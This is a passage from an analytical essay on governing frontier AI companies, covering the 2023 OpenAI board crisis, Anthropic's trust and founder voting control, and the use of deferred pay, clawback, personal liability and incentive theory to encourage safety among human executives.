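The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but over the weekend she joined the executives who wanted Altman back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. OpenAI might also have merged with Anthropic, whose founders had left over disagreements about safety, but Dario Amodei rejected the proposal, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).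 Hours after Shear's appointment, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday the staff sent the board a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than nine in ten employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The staff also complained that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission", which they presented as proof of the board's incompetence. But the mission is about humanity rather than OpenAI, and a board that could never accept the company's destruction would not be much use in the extreme case for which the nonprofit existed.

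The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, though it went ahead after Altman returned. An employee who expected to sell $1 million of shares could lose most of that money if her colleagues left, and she could improve the chances of a sale by signing the letter. Many employees also admired Altman or were angry at directors who would not explain themselves, and once most of the office had signed, refusing took some courage. So nobody can say how many would have signed without the sale.

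On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed his dismissal. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that they had dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

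Toner later gave a fuller account, in which she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dispute was partly about safety, even if it was not about a particular model, because directors cannot supervise safety if they cannot trust what they are told about it.

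The directors gave way because they were about to control a company without employees, not because a court or investor overturned their decision. The staff would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, which already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology and no nonprofit board above it. Even a director who thought only about the mission could have decided that this was worse than having Altman back. Altman's power came from his ability to take the staff with him, and no clause in OpenAI's founding documents dealt with that.

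Defenders of removal power can answer that this board handled the dismissal badly. It had no successor who wanted to stay in the job, it had not prepared its largest partner, and it asked hundreds of people to accept a serious accusation without evidence. A better-prepared board might have won. Critics can fairly reply that a board cannot easily prepare in secret, since anyone it consults might warn the chief executive, and an early warning would have given Altman more time to organise. The affair is good evidence that the legal right to dismiss a leader is not enough, but weaker evidence that dismissal can never work, because it is a single case with an unusually popular leader and a badly timed share sale.

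### The two structures compared

Directors and trustees can only judge a leader on what they know. OpenAI has the advantage here because most of the Foundation's directors learn about the company by sitting on its board, and the chair of its safety committee understands the technology. Anthropic's trustees depend more on the directors they elect. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to respond. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members The Standard names as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows a lot about regulators and dangerous products, but neither man is an AI researcher. Both companies' overseers still get much of their information from the managers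 they oversee, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

The overlap that keeps OpenAI's overseers informed also makes them less independent. Anthropic's trustees have no shares in the company and do not sit on its board, so they can remove a director without losing anything. But being independent of shareholders does not make them committed to safety. Four of the five trustee seats are filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Thezvi regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support that view. They might be very good at spotting dishonest executives but less able to tell whether a model is dangerous.

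Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. The exemption exists because the trust controls most board seats. It is slightly odd that the trust's independence lets the company do without an independent committee.

It is not obvious how either company would replace its leader. Anthropic may be better placed than OpenAI if the trouble is with one person, because it has six other founders who know the company, and some of them could run it. It would be worse placed if the founders stood together. A new chief executive would answer to a board that the trust mostly chose, but her predecessor and his allies would still have 50.1% of the votes on general matters and could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023, whereas Anthropic's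 founders and employees have a formal procedure for overruling the trust. It is less chaotic than a mass resignation and gives extra weight to people who have pledged shares to charity, but employees could still threaten to resign.

Boards could make it easier to replace a chief executive by choosing an emergency successor in advance and telling staff how their shares will vest, and when they can sell them, if the chief executive leaves. A stock market listing also helps, because employees can sell their shares whether or not the chief executive keeps his job. Anthropic employees, for example, can eventually sell theirs on Nasdaq, although they will still care about the price.

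Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so a group that lost interest in safety could replace itself indefinitely with people who agreed with it. The company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough can enforce the trust's terms, but members of the public cannot. Loops also found references to a voting agreement that may limit which directors the trust can choose, and argued that Anthropic should publish it along with the trust agreement because the trust is supposed to serve a public purpose.

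OpenAI's Foundation is accountable to the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can take it to court. This is probably the strongest link between either company and the humanity it is meant to benefit. It is still weak, because the voters of two American states are a small part of humanity, and attorneys general have many duties besides reading model evaluations. They had the most influence in 2025, when OpenAI needed something from them, and would now have to sue to get as much attention.

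### Whether founders are better stewards than outsiders

Anthropic responds to worries about the 50.1% by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This claim has some merit. They left OpenAI over safety, set up the trust voluntarily and pledged most of their wealth to charity. They also understand the technology better than any trustee. A part-time overseer who misjudges a model may stop something useful or miss something terrible, and outsiders have their own incentives, such as avoiding embarrassment.

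The OpenAI affair strengthens this case in one respect. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman came from outside the company, and they lost because the staff trusted him more than them. A founder who orders a delay would probably meet much less resistance. If the seven founders of Anthropic told their employees that a model was too dangerous to release, most would believe them.

Founders also protect a company from its shareholders. Without the Class F share, large funds could elect the minority of directors and pass resolutions demanding faster growth. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors its structure could make it harder to force an unwanted merger or remove directors through a shareholder vote. Someone worried about the mission would welcome both obstacles.

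Investors do not seem to suffer much from founders' control either. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of stock outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand more control, so the control may not have caused the returns. Shareholder returns also don't measure whether founders keep their other promises.

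The stewardship argument depends on the public trusting particular people for a very long time, but founders change their minds, fall out with each other and get used to power. OpenAI's founders also began with a public mission and a structure meant to protect it, and several have since accused each other of betraying it. Anthropic's founders have fortunes in its shares, so they are not neutral judges of whether to slow down. Bernanke and the other trustees know less about AI than the founders do, but they will not make fortunes by approving a release.

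A compromise would be to let founders keep their votes for a fixed period and then ask the trustees or the stockholders to renew them. Anthropic chose instead to end its founders' control when they leave. Thezvi expects that to happen well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves too fast for people to predict or steer what follows. If that is right, the founders will be in control during the years when the mission matters most, and the trustees will be able to dismiss them only if a few thousand employees are willing to allow it.

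## The case for deferred pay, pay recovery and personal liability

A board that cannot dismiss a chief executive, or dismisses her only after she has made a fortune, might still be able to recover some of the money. A homeowner uses the same method when she withholds part of a roofer's payment until it rains, and she can do so without knowing anything about roofing.

Supporters of this approach would treat the leaders of AI companies in the same way, because it is easier to recognise harm after a release than to establish safety before it. On the day of a release, directors have only test results, which may be misleading. Three years later, they may know that the model helped criminals shut down a hospital network, and they can read the warnings that the chief executive received. But they can penalise her financially only if they still hold some of her pay or have the right to recover it.

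### Three ways to keep money at risk

A company that defers a bonus awards it now but pays part of it over several years. The delay lets the company cancel the unpaid part if large losses or misconduct come to light. Bankers call this malus. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, distinguish it from clawback, which means reclaiming money already paid. Malus is much easier to enforce because the company still has the money, and an executive who thinks the decision unfair has to go to court to get it. To claw back a bonus, the company has to go to court itself, and the executive may have spent the money or given it away.

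Anthropic's policy for recovering pay applies when the company restates its accounts. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have this kind of policy, but the required minimum covers only pay that depended on financial results, so it may not cover shares that vest with time. Such a policy would not help a board that wanted to recover pay because a model had hurt people.

Companies can also stop leaders from selling their shares. The Cato Institute describes one proposal to restrict share awards for a period of years and another, from Sanjai Bhagat and Roberta Romano, to restrict them until the executive retires. Executives would then gain nothing from a rise in the share price that reversed before they could sell. But the value of restricted shares, like that of ordinary ones, does not reflect most of the harm that a disaster does to outsiders.

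The third method is to pay her with something like a loan to the company. Suppose the company promises her $50 million in five years and ranks the promise alongside its ordinary debts. If the company thrives, she gets $50 million and no more, but if it collapses, she has to claim alongside the other creditors and may get very little. This is roughly the reverse of an option, which would let her share in the company's growth but not its failure.

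The hired chief executive in the sample contract owned $50 million of shares in a $1 trillion company. Suppose she is considering a release that would raise their value by $10 million if it went well and make them worthless if it ended in disaster. If she cared only about money, she would approve it if the chance of disaster were below one in six. With the $50 million promise, she would have $100 million to lose and would refuse if the chance were above one in eleven. The promise makes her more careful, whereas another $50 million of shares would have left her threshold at one in six.

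It doesn't make her nearly careful enough. The disaster in the earlier example costs the world 51 times as much as it costs the company's owners. To make her as cautious as society would want, the company would have to promise her $2.5 billion, 50 times the value of her shares. A debt-like claim also loses value when a company fails for ordinary reasons, so it would make her wary of bold products as well as dangerous ones. A board could avoid this by making the promise lapse after a safety failure instead of after insolvency, but it would then have to define the failure.

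### Bankers and the financial crisis

Regulators and academics have argued about most of these devices since the financial crisis of 2007–09. Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) argued in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* that the usual complaint about short-term bonuses missed a separate problem. Banks run mostly on borrowed money, so a banker paid in shares is making a heavily leveraged bet on the value of the bank's assets.

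Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, of which it borrowed $95 billion from depositors and bondholders and its shareholders own the remaining $5 billion. If the assets gain 5%, the shares double in value. If the assets lose 10%, the shareholders lose their $5 billion and somebody else loses the other $5 billion. Bebchuk and Spamann therefore proposed tying executives' pay to a wider range of the bank's securities, including its bonds. Executives would then lose money when bondholders did, which would give them some reason to avoid losses larger than the shareholders' $5 billion.

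Their proposal suits AI companies less well than banks. Bondholders bear much of the excess loss when a bank fails, and a board can tie pay to the market price of their bonds. People who would suffer from a pathogen or a cyberattack do not own a security that falls in value when an AI company becomes careless. The price of the company's own bonds would reflect the risk to its lenders, which is only a small part of the total risk.

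Many bank executives had sold shares and collected bonuses for years before the 2008 crisis. Bebchuk, Spamann and Alma Cohen calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Some commentators overlooked such gains when they doubted that pay had caused the crisis. As Bebchuk explains in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *How to fix bankers’ pay*, they assumed that executives had lost their own fortunes along with the shareholders, and inferred that the executives had failed to see the risks. The payouts don't prove that executives took the risks for the money, but they show how much pay was already out of reach by the time anyone wanted to recover it.

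### Britain's named managers

After the crisis it was often hard to say which banker had been in charge of what. Britain's answer was the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016. A bank that wants to appoint a senior manager sends regulators a statement of the areas she will manage, along with a map of who is responsible for what across the firm. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) explains how the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, uses these documents. It can act against a manager personally if it proves three things:

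- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- She was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
- She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent it.

The test for reasonable steps is what a competent manager would have done at the time, in the same job and circumstances. The regulator looks at whether the manager in question dealt promptly with warnings, got independent expert advice where she needed it, and kept an adequate watch on highly profitable business. It would be worth asking the same about a manager's oversight of a popular AI model.

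The government originally wanted managers to prove that they had acted reasonably. Many people protested that this was unfair, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and the burden of proof now rests with the regulator. This would matter a great deal for AI, because a regulator who had to show what a competent manager would have done before releasing an unprecedented model might struggle to find anyone who had faced a similar decision.

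Common practice is not always a defence, however. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. A chief executive who skipped an inexpensive test could face the same argument, even if none of her rivals ran it.

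A separate criminal offence covers decisions that cause a financial institution to fail. Prison is a useful addition to fines because it still hurts someone who is very rich.

Britain is now loosening the regime. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individuals accountable. Much of that burden comes from a related scheme under which banks certify junior staff every year, and several firms said the certificate had become a formality. The government also intends to repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and leave the requirements to regulators. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government has included the necessary changes in proposed legislation.

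### How long to hold back a bonus

British rules on deferral have loosened more sharply. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers from seven years to four. They can now receive the first instalment after one year instead of three (Bank of England, *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, 2025). Banks used to defer 60% of a large bonus, but now they have to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above that.

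The table applies the old and new minimums to a senior manager's £1 million bonus, assuming equal yearly instalments. It shows how much the bank has yet to pay and can therefore cancel.

| Years after the award | Unpaid under the old rules | Unpaid under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
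| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

The PRA looked at how long bad decisions at banks had taken to come to light in recent years. It found that 70% of the bad outcomes emerged within four years, but fewer than half within three. More than half therefore took more than three years to emerge, by which time a manager under the new rules would have at most £117,000 of that bonus left to lose, compared with up to £480,000 under the old ones. The PRA thinks other measures make up for this. For example, it expects banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and banks can cancel unpaid bonuses from other years. It also wanted to help British banks compete for staff.

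An AI company could not do the same calculation, because it doesn't have decades of failures from which to estimate the delay. Bank loans usually go bad within a few years. Nobody knows how long a model's worst effects would take to appear, so a board that chose four years because banks do would be guessing.

### Whether bankers became more careful

The most convincing evidence that personal liability changes behaviour comes from nineteenth-century New England. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied laws on married couples' property that reduced the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect, by protecting more of their household's wealth from creditors. Banks run by these men borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the banker's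 liability had fallen most, as one would expect if liability was the cause. But a founder with $20 billion is in a different position from these bankers, whose household wealth might depend on one local bank.

The evidence on modern pay rules is weaker. In 2010 Britain introduced a pay code for banks that, among other things, made them defer part of their bonuses for at least three years. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared banks with other British companies. They found that both groups came to contribute more to systemic risk, the danger of a failure across the whole financial system, but that the increase was smaller at banks. More bank chief executives also left voluntarily. However, De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, point out that the benefit disappears when British banks are compared with banks in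 the EU or the US. Regulators in many countries were tightening rules at the same time, so the effect of Britain's code is hard to isolate.

Other researchers have used models and experiments. Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan simulated the risks a banker would want to take, based on pay data for US bank chief executives. Their results, which the World Economic Forum (2015) published in summary, suggest that deferral and clawback restrain risk-taking less than a cap on bonuses does. *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses* reports on an investment task done by 153 students. Deferring the bonus did not change the risks they took at first, but it affected how they responded in the second round to gains or losses in the first.

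Actual bonus caps have not performed as well as the simulated one. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found no evidence that the EU's cap made the most affected banks safer, and risk rose on several measures. Banks had raised salaries to compensate, and a banker with a secure salary may worry less about losses. After Britain scrapped the cap in 2023, De Angelis and colleagues found no clear rise in tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses), but the banks borrowed more and their share prices became 15–22% more sensitive to market swings. Tail risk is the closest banking equivalent to the risk of an AI catastrophe, and it is also the hardest risk to detect in two years of data.

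Deferring pay can also make it more expensive. In 2016 Britain lengthened the minimum deferral period for some senior bankers but not for others. Sakalauskaite and Harris compared the two groups at six large banks and found that total pay rose more for the bankers who had to wait longer. The banks also nearly halved the amount they deferred beyond the legal minimum, although this extra had averaged only about 5% of bonuses. Promotions or other new rules may explain some of the rise in pay, but it seems likely that banks partly compensated their staff for the wait.

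People who live under accountability rules tend to say that the rules work. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions by UK Finance, a trade association, found that banks had become more cautious. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* reaches a similar conclusion about Australia's equivalent rules from a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations. These accounts deserve some weight because the managers know what they changed, but few executives would tell a researcher that a law had failed to make them more responsible. Interviewees in Oxford Law Blogs (2024) did not support reports that candidates for senior British jobs were asking for "danger money". If they are right, personal liability may be less of an obstacle to recruitment than AI companies might fear.

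### What AI law requires of leaders

AI law has borrowed the idea of named responsibilities but mostly left out the personal penalties. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Under the code's section on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company can meet its commitment on responsibility by putting suitable executives, such as the head of research, in charge of the risks their own work creates. Another executive who does not run research or products has to monitor how the company manages those risks, and a board committee or an independent body oversees the process.

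The code's chart of responsibilities is quite close to a British bank's, but the penalties differ if something goes wrong. The code binds the company that signs it and contains no fine or ban for the executive named on the chart.

Companies that sign also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". One of the code's examples is giving staff who assess and reduce risks enough independence, and setting their incentives "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking". A company that paid its risk evaluators in cash could cite this example. But it is only an example of good practice, and it doesn't set a required amount of pay or mention deferral or clawback. A company whose chief executive was paid almost entirely in shares could cite the other examples instead, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

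Two American states have gone further in making promises enforceable, but their penalties also fall on companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so its leaders would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

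Lawmakers could hold leaders personally liable by combining these laws with the British method. SB 53 already makes it a violation for a company to ignore its own safety framework, and the EU code provides a model for naming the executive in charge of each risk. A regulator would then need only the power to examine whether that executive took reasonable steps, and to fine or ban her if she did not. The weakness of this approach is that companies write their own frameworks, and leaders who could be held liable for every promise in them would have a strong reason to keep the promises vague.

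### What a catastrophe leaves behind

All of these penalties need someone to impose them, and if AI did the worst that some researchers fear, no compensation committee would be left to cancel a bonus. Even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power because both could do more harm than any industry could pay for. The US has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. An individual's wealth sets a much lower limit on what they can pay, so a manager with $50 million would lose the same amount whether her model did $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage.

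Penalties are therefore more useful when they apply before a disaster, to a skipped test or a hidden result, for example. Such lapses do less harm than a catastrophe and happen more often, so the people responsible will usually still be there to punish. Kierans and colleagues note that under nuclear law, operators remain liable for harm done by intruders if they failed to provide adequate security. A similar rule for AI would help, because a leader who ignored weak safeguards could not excuse herself by blaming the criminals who got past them.

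Deferral and recovery are harder to apply to wealth that leaders already own. A company can defer next year's award, but not the far larger shareholding that a founder has had since the beginning. Founders would have to agree voluntarily to restrictions on those shares, perhaps by promising not to sell most of them for ten years. Hired managers can also avoid the loss of deferred pay, because a rival may offer to replace whatever they would forfeit by leaving.

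Fear of punishment can also encourage people to hide problems. Suppose that a chief executive with $20 million of deferred pay discovers a dangerous flaw in a model a year after its release. If she reports it, the board will cancel $5 million for her original carelessness. If she keeps quiet and someone finds out, she will lose all $20 million. On average, she loses less by keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 25%. If an honest report cost her only $1 million, she would report the flaw whenever that chance was above 5%. A board that never penalised honest reports would hear about more flaws, but executives would have less reason to avoid them in the first place.

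Evidence from the New England bankers suggests that liability doesn't always lead to silence. Those with less to lose were slower to admit their losses, perhaps because a banker who could lose his own house wants to know about bad loans early. Companies that sign the EU code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. That protects the company, but the executive who has to approve the report may still worry about her bonus.

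## Whether paying for one measure draws effort away from the rest

In the sample contract for a hired chief executive, 60% of her safety score came from incident grades and outside tests, and the certifiers' judgement covered everything else. Supporters of such contracts think paying for part of safety is better than paying for none of it. Opponents think it can be worse, because people neglect whatever doesn't earn them money.

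The management scholar Steven Kerr described this problem in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote professors for their publications. Kerr identified two main causes, a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much emphasis on the most visible parts of a job (quoted in Gibbons, 2001, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*).

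Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the related idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A count of incidents may be an accurate guide to safety until somebody's bonus depends on it. Staff then have a reason to classify fewer events as incidents. Kerr's problem can arise even if the measure stays accurate, as when a university that rewards publications counts them perfectly and still gets worse teaching.

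### A manager with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned Kerr's worry into a mathematical model. They began with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking so that they could drill pupils in the skills on the test.

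In one version of the model, a manager divides her time between two tasks and finds them equally demanding. She is happy to work up to a certain point and needs extra pay only to go beyond it. Her employer can measure only one of the tasks, but if she does none of the other, her work on the measured task is worthless.

Suppose a chief executive will happily work 50 hours a week for her salary, and the value of her week is her hours on revenue multiplied by her hours on safety. On a flat salary she has no reason to prefer either task, so she follows the board's wishes and spends 25 hours on each, for a value of 625. The board then adds a bonus for revenue. She now works 60 hours, but any hour spent on safety would cost her some of the bonus, so she spends all 60 on revenue and the value of her week falls to zero. Even a tiny bonus would have this effect, because she had no financial reason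 to choose safety. Flat pay is therefore best. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this is true here even for a manager who doesn't mind risk, whereas economists usually explain flat pay by people's dislike of risk.

If the board could also measure safety, it could pay the same rate for both tasks. She would then be willing to spend 30 hours on each, for a value of 900. But the two rates would have to match. Holmstrom (2018) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that if the second measure is unreliable, the employer has to weaken both rewards, because a strong reward for an unreliable measure makes the manager's income depend too much on luck.

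The model seems to support opponents of safety bonuses, but it is at least as strong an argument against paying leaders in shares. A large shareholding already rewards a leader strongly for growth. In the strict version of the model, her shares would have stopped her doing any unmeasured safety work, so a bonus for measured safety could only take time away from raising revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that an employer cannot choose the right reward for one activity by looking at that activity alone.

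Real leaders who hold shares presumably do some safety work that nobody measures, and a bonus for measured work could reduce it. The risk is greatest when both kinds of work need the same people. If the chief executive's bonus depends on outside tests, her safety researchers may spend more time preparing for those tests and less time looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. If the sales staff carry on as before, a bonus that the board meant to shift effort from revenue to safety could mostly move effort around within the safety team.

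### The angle between the measure and the goal

The economist George Baker, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), judges a performance measure by its distortion as well as its risk. Distortion is the mismatch between what the measure rewards and what the organisation values. Gibbons shows how to calculate the damage this mismatch does.

Suppose a safety manager can both run standard tests and search for dangers that no test covers. A unit of testing is worth 1 to the organisation and a unit of searching is worth 3. Her bonus depends on a safety score, which rises by 1 for each unit of testing but only 0.5 for each unit of searching. The personal cost of her effort is half the sum of the squares of the two amounts, and her pay has to cover it. The surplus is the value of her work minus this cost.

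Ideally, she would do 1 unit of testing and 3 of searching, which would produce a value of 10 at a cost of 5, leaving a surplus of 5. But if she cares only about money, the number of units of testing she does will equal the bonus per point, and she will do half as much searching.

| Bonus per point | Testing | Searching | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
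| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15.6 | −3.1 |
| Ideal effort | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The best bonus is 2 per point, and it achieves only half the attainable surplus. With a bonus of 4, the organisation gets work of the ideal value but pays twice as much as it needs to, because she does far too much testing. With a bonus of 5, it would be better off paying nothing for the score.

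The reason is easier to see on a graph with testing on the horizontal axis and searching on the vertical. An arrow for the organisation's values goes 1 across and 3 up, while an arrow for the score goes 1 across and 0.5 up. The angle between them is 45 degrees, which has a cosine of about 0.71. With these costs, the best bonus achieves a share of the attainable surplus equal to the square of the cosine, which here is one half. The share would be all of the surplus if the arrows pointed the same way and none of it if they were at right angles. A larger bonus pushes the manager further along the score's arrow, but the organisation needs a better measure to change the arrow's direction.

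Gibbons also uses this model to show that a measure can closely track the goal and still be a poor basis for pay. Suppose the police arrest a gang that had been using AI models for fraud. Recorded incidents fall and the public is safer, so the incident count tracks safety well. But the manager played no part in the arrests, and her easiest way to lower the count may still be to leave some incidents unrecorded. A board should therefore ask what people would do to improve a measure before it asks how well the measure has tracked safety in the past.

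### When a partial measure is worse than none

In the safety manager's case, a modest bonus is much better than none, but in the chief executive's case any bonus for revenue alone is ruinous. The difference comes mostly from assuming that the chief executive does useful work without a bonus and that her tasks compete for her time. The safety manager is assumed to do nothing without a bonus, and running more tests does not make searching harder for her. Gibbons points out that his version leaves out competition for attention, which may be important.

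The next table changes both assumptions for the safety manager. Her conscience now makes her value each unit of searching as much as a payment of 1, and she receives a bonus only for testing. In the middle two columns, each task makes the other harder, which adds half the product of the two efforts to her cost. In the last two, each task makes the other easier, which subtracts the same amount.

| Bonus for testing | Testing, if tasks compete | Searching, if tasks compete | Testing, if tasks help each other | Searching, if tasks help each other |
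|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

A bonus of 2 ends the searching when the tasks compete, but increases it when they help each other. So supporters and opponents of partial measures may each be right about different kinds of safety work. Running standard tests could help researchers notice strange behaviour worth investigating, but writing reports to satisfy a target probably wouldn't.

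Rewarding one task can encourage work on another only if doing the first makes the second easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that there is no similar effect when the two tasks merely produce better results together. Anthropic calls capability and safety "mutually reinforcing". If this means that work on powerful models makes safety research easier, then rewarding capability work may also encourage safety work. But leaders still have to choose where to spend their time if it means only that the public benefits more from a powerful model when the model is also safe.

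It takes a larger bonus to draw a manager away from her other tasks if she cares more about the mission. If the safety manager cared three times as much about it and her tasks competed for her effort, the bonus for testing would have to reach 6 before she stopped searching.

Both models also assume that pay rises steadily with the measure, but many real bonuses jump at a threshold. Suppose a manager earns a $1 million bonus if her company has fewer than ten incidents in a year. If it has had nine by December, she has a strong reason to delay recording the tenth until January. If it has already had fifteen, the bonus gives her no reason to prevent another. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) shows that pay that rises steadily can be best when a manager can secretly take extra risks, does not mind risk and has limited losses. The gate in the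 sample contract has the same weakness as the incident threshold, because a chief executive who has already skipped one required test that year loses no more of her award by skipping others.

### Weaker rewards all round

The simplest remedy is to reward the measured task less. For a head of safety, this means a good salary with no shares and no bonus for the number of tests her team completes. The board can still look at the number, but she doesn't lose money when she moves researchers to a danger that no test covers.

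For a chief executive, this means weakening the reward for growth before adding one for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar pattern in fast food. At the time, franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales, before costs, while managers of nearly identical chain-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. A franchise owner who let her restaurant decline would lose part of its long-term value, but a manager on a sales bonus could let hers decline at the chain's expense. Shares give an AI company's leader a similar interest in the company's long-term value, but they don't make her bear most of the harm to outsiders.

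Weaker rewards also call for stricter limits on outside business. In the model, a manager who gains little from doing her main job well has more reason to spend time on her own ventures, so her employer should forbid more of them. OpenAI did nearly the opposite with Sam Altman, who had almost no financial stake in its success but kept a large portfolio of other investments. The same limits would also help with conflicts of interest, which the model doesn't address.

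Even under flat pay, Holmstrom points out, people who want promotion or praise concentrate on their most visible work. Leaders, for example, receive far more public attention for launching a model than for deciding not to. Holmstrom adds that performance indicators can have a surprisingly strong effect even when bonuses are modest, because staff learn from them what management wants. A board that published a safety score without tying pay to it, as some critics of bonuses might prefer, could therefore distort effort too, though probably less.

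### Separate jobs for separate tasks

If the trouble comes from giving one person both easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks, the employer can split them between two people. Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer who can freely divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. In their model, each task should be the responsibility of only one worker. One worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the rest, with weaker rewards and a lighter workload.

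An AI company could therefore pay its head of sales by commission and its head of safety by salary. It could likewise split the safety department into one team that runs standard tests to agreed targets and another that looks for unfamiliar dangers and has no targets. The targets would then give the second team no reason to drop its work, as long as managers did not move its researchers to the first team whenever that team fell behind.

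Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely employers can divide work, and a chief executive's job, for example, is hard to divide. She decides how much computing power the safety team gets, and she settles the argument when the head of sales wants to release a model and the head of safety doesn't. Separating those two jobs makes each side's case clearer, but she still faces the same conflict. A company can take some decisions away from her, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can already stop a release. But she would still control budgets, hiring and deadlines, which greatly affect how safe a model is by the time anyone has to decide whether to release it.

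### Judgement instead of a formula

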